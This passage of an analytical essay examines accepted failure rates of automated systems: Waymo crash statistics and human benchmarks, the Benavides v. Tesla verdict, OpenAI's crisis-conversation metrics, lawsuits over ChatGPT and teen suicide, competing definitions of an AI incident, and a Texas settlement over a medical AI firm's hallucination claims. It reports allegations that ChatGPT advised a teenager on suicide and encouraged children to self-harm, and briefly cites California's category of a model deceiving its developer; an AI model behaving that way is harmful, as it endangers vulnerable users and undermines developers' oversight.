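| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
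| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% | 92–98% |

The ranges are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes and treat the human rate as exact. The range for serious injuries is wide because it depends on only about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

All these figures include crashes that someone else caused, which probably account for many of the crashes that driverless cars still have. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes, which made up nearly half of their injury crashes. A driverless car can avoid running a red light more easily than it can avoid being hit from behind.

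### Choosing the human benchmark

NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator, estimates that about 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to allow for them. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury crash rate would be about 74 percent lower than the human rate, instead of 82 percent. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries, which probably makes those comparisons slightly unfavourable to its cars.

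Location matters more, because the human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's San Francisco cars have 90 percent fewer injury crashes than the local benchmark, but only 66 percent fewer than the Phoenix one. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) sets out an earlier version of the comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. The current version also gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. It leaves out freeways, and it can't adjust for time of day because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour.

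Calculating the human crash rate the wrong way could make a robotaxi look nearly twice as dangerous as it is by comparison. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles is as crash-prone as they are, but it would look twice as bad if we divided the number of human crashes by total human mileage, as official summaries often do.

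The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety features. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims over 25 million miles to test how much the age of the cars mattered. Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than people driving models from 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

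### An independent check and the federal reporting rules

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund. It used crash reports from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in four cities. Waymo's cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent range of roughly 60 to 76 percent based on its 64 crashes.

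The reduction in injury crashes was 81 percent, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. But the results for all crashes varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent decisions about which crashes the police would have heard about.

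The researchers had to make that decision themselves for each report. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, regardless of fault. Until the rule changed in 2025, it covered events as minor as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. IIHS examined 736 public-road crashes that happened with the automation engaged and judged only 22 percent serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police.

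Requiring a company to report every qualifying crash, rather than only those it caused, has the large advantage that the company doesn't judge its own fault. It also reveals patterns that a fault-based rule would hide. If robotaxis braked so abruptly that other drivers kept hitting them, each crash might legally be the other driver's fault, but the regulator would still want to know about them.

However, companies don't have to report how far their cars drive. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo, and 10 for Zoox, which Amazon owns, but neither count can be turned into a rate without mileage. Waymo supplies its mileage voluntarily, so the public can calculate an accepted failure rate only for Waymo.

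The results may also not extend to other driving conditions. Analysts cited in Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The cities where they operate also get little snow. A low crash rate in Phoenix is therefore weak evidence of how safely the cars would drive on a winter night in Minneapolis.

### Deaths and the rule of three

Waymo's leaders expect one of their cars to kill somebody. Futurism quotes Tekedra Mawakana, the company's co-chief executive, as saying of such events, "we don't say 'whether.' We say 'when.' And we plan for them." When an interviewer at a technology conference in October 2025 asked her whether society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi, she said she thought it would.

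The Daily Dot reported that many people found it callous of Waymo's co-CEO, Mawakana, to say that society will accept a death. But a company that expects to drive billions of miles and denies that anyone will die is either ignorant or dishonest. Mawakana also said that society needs a high enough safety bar for companies to meet, and she challenged competitors to publish their safety records, according to The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death*. She was unusually open in acknowledging statistical knowledge that deaths will occur, although she did not say how many would be acceptable.

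Showing that robotaxis kill fewer people than human drivers takes an enormous number of miles. Under the statistical "rule of three", if an event hasn't happened in n independent trials, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. For example, a drug that harms none of 300 patients could still harm up to 1 in 100. The rule follows because an event with probability p in each trial has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of never happening in n trials. When p is small, this is close to e^(−np), which equals 5 percent when np ≈ 3.

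Kalra and Paddock, of the American research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. For the upper bound to fall to that rate, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million) without a death.

Waymo was less than 4 million miles short of that distance at the end of June 2026. It was driving more than 4 million miles a week, so it should have passed 275 million in July and reached about 360 million by early December. But it hasn't met the condition of no deaths if crashes count regardless of fault. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit a Waymo from behind, and another driver then hit the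 motorcyclist, who died.

The required distance rises to about 435 million miles with one death and about 580 million with two. If those were the only two deaths by June 2026, the rate was 0.74 per 100 million miles, with a 95 percent range from about 0.1 to 2.7. On deaths alone, Waymo could be anywhere from ten times safer than the average American driver to more than twice as dangerous. The national average is also a rough benchmark, because it includes rural roads and freeways.

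The test is hard to pass even for a very safe fleet. A fleet five times safer than the average driver would still have a 45 percent chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths, so it combines them with serious injuries. The large reduction in serious injuries makes a reduction in deaths likely. Waymo also used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but Waymo built the simulation and chose the software.

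### Better than which driver?

The average driver is the easiest standard to measure, but it is not very demanding. Streetsblog USA called the human bar "way too low" in its headline on the IIHS study. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state highway safety officials, made nearly the opposite complaint in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*. He said people expect driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the human record. These complaints can both be right, since a society that tolerates too many human crashes sets a poor benchmark, but it may still be irrational to reject a machine that causes fewer.

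Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make the roads safer overall. If the average driver had 4 injury crashes per million miles and a careful, competent driver had 2.5, a robotaxi with 3 would be safer than average but would not meet the British standard.

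The 2.5 would be difficult to measure because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo has tried to avoid this problem by simulating an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the hazard, and comparing how often that driver and its own system avoid a collision. The simulated driver never looks at a phone, so in that respect it is a stricter standard than real drivers. But the comparison only covers selected traffic conflicts and doesn't produce a crash rate for a year of ordinary driving.

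People often want more than either standard requires. Liu, Yang and Xu surveyed 499 people in China for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019). Their results implied that driverless cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable, and about half the participants wanted a risk roughly a hundred times lower than the current one. Waymo's injury crash rate is 5.6 times lower than the human benchmark overall and only 2.9 times lower in Los Angeles, both far short of a hundredfold reduction.

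People want driverless cars to be safer than human drivers partly because of how they rate their own driving. In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan ran three studies with 4,566 participants and found that most people consider themselves better than average drivers, so a car that is only safer than the average driver doesn't look like an improvement to them. They also found a general reluctance to trust algorithms. People's high opinion of their own driving gives regulators little reason to demand extra safety, because most people can't be much safer than average. But passengers also give up control, and pedestrians never agreed to having the technology tested around them, so wanting a driverless car to be safer than a human driver isn't simply a mistake.

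Under another standard, a court considers whether the car drove with reasonable care on the occasion when someone was hurt, not how safely it drives on average. Widen and Koopman argue for this approach in *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023). They would hold the manufacturer responsible if a computer drives in a way that would be negligent for a person. A person who runs a red light is negligent even after thirty years of safe driving, and a robotaxi's good record would not excuse the same mistake. This standard is also much easier for an injured person to use, because a lawyer can compare the car's behaviour with ordinary traffic rules without analysing its software.

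### The argument for early release

Waiting until driverless cars are very safe also puts lives at risk, because human drivers go on having fatal crashes in the meantime. In another RAND study, *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves modelled releasing driverless cars when they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver and compared this with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all their scenarios, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades.

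Suppose human drivers in one region kill 1,000 people a year, and driverless cars that are 10 percent safer could do a fifth of the driving now. Releasing them would save 20 lives a year. Waiting ten years would lead to 200 more deaths, and it could make up for them only if early release made later cars less safe or less common.

One terrible crash can remove a fleet from the road, and might turn the public against safer fleets as well. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian along the road after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis the following year. Early release also changes who gets hurt. The 180 people whom the new cars kill each year in the example may not be among the 200 whom human drivers would have killed, so the lower total does not help them.

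A rate per mile also doesn't account for the extra traffic that cheap robotaxis could create. Waymo argues that total driving would have to grow by more than 80 percent to cancel the benefit, but this understates its case. With an injury crash rate 82 percent below the human rate, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

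### Benavides v. Tesla

A good average safety record is a strong argument for allowing a product on the road but, as with the Pinto, it doesn't answer a claim about one avoidable crash. A Florida lawsuit against Tesla illustrates the difference, though it concerned a driver-assistance system rather than a driverless car. The system, Autopilot, requires a person to watch the road at all times.

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot engaged. He pressed the accelerator, which overrode the system's limit of 45 miles per hour for that road, and reached 62. He then dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

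The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, lists the evidence presented before trial. The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the SUV, but didn't sound an alarm or brake. The owner's manual said Autosteer, Autopilot's steering feature, was for highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers use it on two-lane roads like this one. Tesla's expert admitted that the company could have prevented that use. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, which Tesla recorded without significantly restricting his use of the system. Nearly 7 percent of respondents to an internal Tesla survey thought the name Autopilot meant that the car could drive itself.

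Other evidence favoured Tesla. McGee knew it was his job to watch for stop signs and admitted that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have dropped his phone and crashed even without Autopilot. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer.

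Tesla had often said in public that Autopilot made drivers safer. Even if that was true on average, it wouldn't have answered the plaintiffs' claim. Suppose a driver-assistance system prevents 100 crashes and causes 10, and a simple restriction on where drivers can use it would prevent 8 of those 10 while keeping nearly all the benefit. The system does far more good than harm without the restriction, but the company could still have avoided those 8 crashes. The risk-utility test compares the product with a safer version of it, whereas a claim to beat human drivers compares it with driving without it. An expert for the plaintiffs cited Tesla's safety claims as a reason for ordinary buyers to expect that the car would avoid such a crash or at least warn of it.

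The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have restricted where Autopilot worked, installed a camera to check that the driver was watching, and included automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) replies that none of these measures was standard in 2019 and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. It adds that braking for obstacles beside the road would sometimes make a car stop unnecessarily and cause a rear-end collision. That is a serious objection to the automatic braking but not to restricting where Autopilot worked, since General Motors already restricted its own system to suitable roads. The district court had also held that following industry standards is evidence of a safe design but does not prove it.

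The Chamber worries more broadly that a company that adds a safety feature can be sued for not adding more, while one that adds nothing is left alone, which could deter useful inventions. Whether this worry is justified depends partly on whether the feature created a new danger, such as by encouraging drivers to look away. If Autopilot did that, Tesla was being asked to address a risk it had introduced, not just to improve on an ordinary car.

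In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026).

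The outcome depended partly on the fact that the victims, Benavides Leon and Angulo, were bystanders. If McGee, the driver, had sued, his 67 percent share of the fault would have left him with nothing in most states, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. A pedestrian hit by a robotaxi is also a bystander, but there is no human driver to take two-thirds of the blame, so the company would have to answer for the driving as well as the design.

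## ChatGPT users in crisis and the definition of an AI incident

A robotaxi company can divide its crashes by the miles its cars have driven. The best-known figures on chatbot users in a mental health crisis measure how many users show signs of crisis and how well models respond in a set of difficult conversations, rather than how often chatbots fail in use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI also reported that an updated GPT-5 model met the company's standard in 91 percent of a set of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77 percent for the previous version.

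### What the percentages measure

The first two figures describe ChatGPT's users, not its responses. City AM's *ChatGPT* converts the 0.07 percent into roughly 560,000 people a week, which implies about 800 million weekly users. On that basis, 0.15 percent is 1.2 million people. City AM presents these numbers as a count of users at risk, but they would be the same if ChatGPT had responded perfectly to every user.

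These estimates are also rough. OpenAI explains that when a condition is rare, a detector that catches most real cases will also raise many false alarms. Suppose 800,000 of the 800 million users are really in danger, and the detector catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 0.06 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 1.2 million people, 720,000 correctly and about 480,000 wrongly. It would also miss 80,000 who are in danger. The 0.15 and 0.07 percent groups also overlap, because one person can show both kinds of signs.

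The 91 percent does describe the model, and the remaining 9 percent is a failure rate. But both figures come from a test of more than 1,000 conversations that OpenAI selected because they were likely to produce bad responses, and the company warns that such error rates don't represent ordinary use. An automated grader compared the responses with OpenAI's written standard. Clinicians who judged responses for the company agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so a different panel might have set a different standard. Khlaaf distinguishes requirements, which state what the makers want a system to do, from safety, which concerns the harm it causes, and the 91 percent measures how well the model met a requirement.

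OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores on related tests before and after the same update. As failure rates, they are:

| Test | August 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm: intent | 12.6% | 6.7% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 72.7% | 7.4% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 49.3% | 2.4% |
| False answers to factual questions | 49% | 52% |

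OpenAI built the tests on psychosis and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly. Such tests favour a new model, which may fail on different cases, so the large falls in those two rows probably overstate the improvement. The result on the SimpleQA questions, in the last row, got slightly worse, but OpenAI kept the update. In effect, the company accepted a little more of one kind of failure along with much less of another, and few people would object to that.

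### Why multiplying them gives no count of harm

The number of suicidal users ChatGPT fails each week can't be estimated by multiplying 1.2 million people by 9 percent, which gives 108,000. The 9 percent is a share of test conversations, not people, and those conversations were unusually hard. Someone in crisis may also exchange dozens of messages with ChatGPT. If each response had an independent 1 percent chance of falling short, a person who received 50 of them would have about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one bad one. The true number could therefore be higher or lower than 108,000.

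A bad response also isn't the same as harm. A response might fall short only because it leaves out a crisis line, and most people who received it would not be harmed by the omission. A response that meets the standard may still fail to help, and some of the people in most danger may say nothing that a detector would recognise.

The figure closest to an accepted failure rate would be the share of real crisis conversations in which ChatGPT responds badly. OpenAI estimates that its rate of substandard responses about self-harm and suicide fell by 65 percent, but its announcement doesn't give the rate before or after. The rate could have fallen from 10 percent to 3.5 percent, for example, or from 0.1 percent to 0.035 percent. If each of the 1.2 million people received one relevant response a week, that would leave 42,000 bad responses a week in the first case and 420 in the second. OpenAI needed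 some estimate of how often its models fell short to calculate the reduction, so it should know roughly which case is closer to the truth.

### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after extensive conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the chatbot advised him on how to kill himself, and their lawyers say they will prove that OpenAI rushed it to market for profit (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*).

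OpenAI answered in November that a full reading of the chats showed that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. PC Gamer quoted the company as also blaming his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product.

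The word "unforeseeable" is hard to reconcile with the estimate OpenAI had published four weeks earlier, because a company that counts suicidal conversations every week can foresee that there will be more. Lawyers usually list every available defence at this stage, though, and the court will care about what OpenAI knew before April 2025, not in October. But in its October announcement, OpenAI referred to its "longstanding" safety measurements for suicide and self-harm, which suggests it had been testing for the problem for some time.

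The 100 referrals are relevant evidence, but weaker than they seem. A chatbot that gave someone 100 suitable responses and 5 dangerous ones would score 95 percent, and the 5 could still matter more than the 100. Such a mix is more likely in long conversations, which OpenAI calls a particularly challenging setting. OpenAI estimates that its latest models stayed more than 95 percent reliable in a test of long conversations.

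His parents also face the problem of proof that Bertha's tunnel workers had, because a failure rate alone can't show that ChatGPT contributed to the death of one person who was already at risk.

Many similar cases are pending. A California court coordinated twelve of them in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and lawyers filed four more in October. Some lawsuits concern violence against other people. In one, about the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

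That defence relies on Simons's distinction between statistical and individualised knowledge, which is harder to maintain once a company's software flags particular conversations. If the software flags them only in an anonymous sample, the company learns how many users are in crisis but not who they are. If it scans live conversations and the company can link them to accounts, the company has the information it would need to act.

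### The states' lawsuits

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) argues that the harm was foreseeable and that OpenAI ignored dangers it knew about. It quotes the company's 2023 report on GPT-4, which said the model might give advice on committing crimes when given unsafe input. Like the internal studies at Ford and General Motors, this frank technical report has become evidence of what the company knew. The *Complaint* also alleges that OpenAI cut months of safety testing for GPT-4o, the model Raine used, to one week so that it could launch a day before a Google release.

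Eight more states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the lawsuits share the same lawyers and long identical passages, and that their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe. Oregon followed in November with a claim for $2.035 billion. Its attorney general, Dan Rayfield, alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged children to kill themselves and said "we cannot let this be an acceptable business model" (Oregon Department of Justice, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*, 2026).

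These states rely mainly on consumer protection law. Unlike Raine's parents, they can try to win by showing that what OpenAI told the public differed from what it knew, without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death or that its failure rate was unreasonable. Rayfield said no specific incident in Oregon had prompted his lawsuit, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). New Mexico won $942 million against Meta on a similar claim.

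The number of people affected can also increase the penalty. Florida's law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. If a court treated each of 10,000 misled users as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $100 million.

OpenAI replied to the eight states that it had built industry-leading protections for young users, and that "while no system can be perfect" it would keep adding safeguards. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the company is expected to argue in court that ChatGPT's outputs are protected speech and that the people harmed were in crisis long before they opened the app. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports OpenAI's claims that nearly nine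 in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. These figures are little help in understanding the small group who confide in it for hours.

No system can be perfect, and a court shouldn't treat every failure as proof of deception. But the statement would be a better defence if OpenAI had told parents how often its safeguards fail. Oregon alleges that the version for teenagers, introduced in August 2026, is easy to bypass and didn't alert parents when a young user asked about suicide or self-harm. Publishing a failure rate for real conversations would make it harder to accuse the company of hiding the danger, but easier to prove that the company knew about it.

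### How five systems classify the same events

Lawsuits take years, and most failures never lead to one. Whether anyone records the others depends partly on what counts as an AI incident.

- **OECD.** The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of AI directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, human or other legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is something that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident".
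- **AI Incident Database.** This public collection of reports covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. It calls a harm that has yet to occur or be detected an "issue".
- **EU AI Act.** Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights.
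- **California.** A 2025 law on the most advanced AI models lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". They are death or injury caused by unauthorised access to a model's weights, death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk.
- **MIT AI Risk Repository.** This catalogue classifies risks from published sources, not individual events. It codes a risk as intentional if it arises from an expected outcome of pursuing a goal and as unintentional if the outcome is unexpected. "Other" covers risks whose source doesn't make the intention clear.

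The table shows how they apply to four events if the failed response contributed to the death and the developer knew its models sometimes failed in this way.

| | One death after a failed response | A published 9% test failure rate | A rise in that rate | A million minor false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Incident | Arguably a hazard | Arguably a hazard | Usually neither |
| AI Incident Database | Incident | Issue at most | Issue at most | Usually neither |
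| EU AI Act | Serious incident | No | No | Usually no |
| California | Usually no | No | No | No |
| MIT coding of intent | Unclear | Unclear | Unintentional if unexpected | Unclear |

None of the first four definitions makes an exception for harm that the developer foresaw, so a death within an accepted failure rate counts as an incident just as an unexpected one does. The OECD's definition also includes harm from the ordinary use of a system, so a death could be an incident even if every response had met OpenAI's standard. This fits Khlaaf's view that safety has to cover the harm a system does while meeting its specification.

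Definitions of an AI incident differ in how much proof they require that the AI caused the harm. The AI Incident Database accepts allegations and lists Raine's death. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident once it finds or suspects a causal link, normally within 15 days of learning of the incident, or 10 days for a death. Draft guidance that the European Commission published in September 2025 interprets indirect harm broadly, including cases where a doctor harms a patient by relying on an AI system's misreading of a medical scan. But a provider that believes its product didn't cause a death, as OpenAI says of Raine's, may decide it has nothing to report. A general chatbot isn't normally a high-risk system, so Article 73 usually wouldn't apply to it, but Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to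 report serious incidents.

California's definition leaves out most chatbot deaths. A model that gives a bad answer hasn't obviously escaped anyone's control, and a catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that contributed to 60 deaths in 60 separate conversations wouldn't meet the death threshold, because each death would be a separate incident. Failures that developers accept usually cause harm this way, one person at a time. The law is aimed at disasters such as an attack with a biological weapon, so this is a limit of its scope more than a drafting mistake.

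### Rates, rises and small harms

A failed test harms nobody, so a 9 percent failure rate can't be an incident in itself. It fits the engineering idea of a hazard, which Khlaaf defines as a condition that can result in harm. But every language model has some failure rate, so if publishing one were enough to create an official hazard, the label would apply to every model all the time and convey very little. It would also fall first on the developers that publish their results.

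A rise in the rate is more useful to a regulator because it suggests that something has changed. None of the definitions singles out a rise, although the EU requires trend reporting for medical devices. If the 9 percent became 15 percent, the model might have got worse or the test might have got harder. OpenAI designs its tests to stay difficult as models improve, and warns that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. To tell the difference, someone would need to keep an old test unchanged and run it on each new model.

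Minor false answers raise the opposite problem, because each is too small to record. If a million wrong answers waste five minutes each, the total is about nine and a half years, but most people would not call any of these losses an injury. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* gives a reason not to add up such losses. However, a million wrong answers about the same voting deadline could harm a community or interfere with a legal right, and would then meet the OECD's definition.

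### Harm that is foreseen but unwanted

The MIT coding has a different gap, which is that none of its categories for intent fits an accepted failure well. Read literally, it makes the failure intentional, because a developer that knows its model's failure rate expects some bad responses when it releases the model. The Restatement rejects that reading of "intent" for Agatha, the careful tunnel builder. Coding the failure as unintentional requires reading "expected" as "wanted". "Other" doesn't fit well either, because the developer's state of mind may be clear.

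In the repository's first version, which covered 777 risks, 35 percent were intentional and 37 percent unintentional. These figures can't show how many of the risks someone foresaw and accepted. The repository could fix this by recording separately whether anyone wanted the harm and whether anyone expected it. Harm from deliberate attacks would be classed as wanted, harm from accidents as neither wanted nor expected, and harm from accepted failures as expected but unwanted.

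### Should accepted failures have their own category?

The argument for a separate category for accepted failure rates is that a regulator could receive an accurate report of every death and still not know how often the chatbot responds badly, whether the rate is rising or who decided to tolerate it. It also couldn't read a million reports of minor errors. The separate category could require the developer to state the rate, its denominator, the test used to measure it and the failure rate at which the developer would withdraw or change the product.

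The main fear is that developers could use the category as an excuse, by registering a generous rate and then describing every death within it as expected. The word "accepted" might suggest that society had agreed to the risk, when only the company had. Rayfield's remark about an "acceptable business model" shows how strongly people may object to that idea. Regulators might also start to ignore a familiar rate, as they can with a drug reaction already on the label.

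This danger is serious if developers can register a rate instead of reporting individual harms, but much smaller if they must do both. Each death or serious injury should still count as an incident that the developer must report individually, even when it falls within the expected rate, just as robotaxi companies must report qualifying crashes regardless of fault. Summaries would then replace individual reports only for minor failures. Lawmakers should also specify that registering a rate gives no protection from liability.

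With those limits, registration could hurt developers more often than it helps them. A company that had recorded how often its chatbot responds badly to suicidal users could hardly tell a court that such a conversation was unforeseeable. Companies would therefore have a reason not to measure the rate, and probably only the most careful would join a voluntary scheme, so measurement would have to be compulsory.

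A drawback of compulsory measurement is that it requires a company to examine conversations that people regard as private, often when they are in severe distress. Sampling would reduce the intrusion. If 1 percent of responses in crisis conversations were bad, a random sample of 10,000 of those responses would normally give an estimate between 0.8 and 1.2 percent, which is precise enough to reveal a large rise without anyone reading the other conversations. The company would still need an automated system to find the crisis conversations, and the sample would miss any that the system failed to recognise.

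## Pieces Technologies and the disclosure of error rates

A company that measures its failure rate still has to explain what the number means. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. In September 2024 it settled allegations by the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, that it had made false and misleading claims about its products' accuracy and safety.

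### The Texas settlement

At least four major Texas hospitals were sending Pieces their patients' data in real time. Paxton's investigation found that the company's stated error rates were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals, according to a press release from the Texas Attorney General (2024). The release does not estimate the true rate.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its rate, and the settlement left the dispute over the rate unresolved. According to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company complained that the press release misrepresented the agreement, which doesn't mention safety. Pieces also said that the industry had no standard scale for the severity of hallucinations in hospital summaries, so it had spent several years building its own.

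The agreement carries no fine and lasts five years, though Pieces can ask to end it after one. If Pieces uses an accuracy metric in its marketing, it must disclose how it defines and calculates that metric. It must also tell current and future customers about any uses of its products that it knows to be harmful or potentially harmful. Under Section 17.58 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code, breaking such an agreement counts as evidence of a consumer protection violation unless the company rebuts it. Individuals keep their right to sue.

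Pieces must explain a metric only if it advertises one. A rule like this can make companies' claims clearer, but it can also encourage them to stop publishing their error rates to avoid having to explain them.

### What 1 in 100,000 could mean

Pieces had earlier published a much higher figure. When Pieces Technologies (2023) announced its millionth summary, it gave a hallucination rate of "<.001" and a severe hallucination rate of less than 0.1 percent. Read as a decimal, .001 is 0.1 percent, or 1 in 1,000, but read as a percentage it is 1 in 100,000, the rate Pieces later advertised. The severe rate may have fallen a hundredfold in a year, but a hospital couldn't tell that from the figures.

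Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by the time of the settlement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. A rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean about 54 severe hallucinations in that many summaries, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 5,400.

The error rate is higher per patient than per summary because the first million summaries covered about 72,000 patients, an average of about 14 summaries each. If errors are independent, a rate of 1 severe hallucination per 1,000 summaries would affect about 1 patient in 70, and a rate of 1 per 100,000 would affect about 1 in 7,200.

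A Pieces spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company selects summaries at random, a second AI system flags any that may contain a severe hallucination, and a physician reviews the flagged ones. This saves physicians a lot of reading, but they never see the errors that the second system misses. If it misses half of them, the true rate is twice the measured rate. Pieces could estimate the share it misses by planting known errors in test summaries and counting how many the system flags.

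Physicians could read every sampled summary instead, but by the rule of three they would have to read 300,000 without finding a severe hallucination to support a claimed rate of less than 1 in 100,000. At five minutes each, that would take one physician 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work.

### Legal research tools that promised to avoid hallucination

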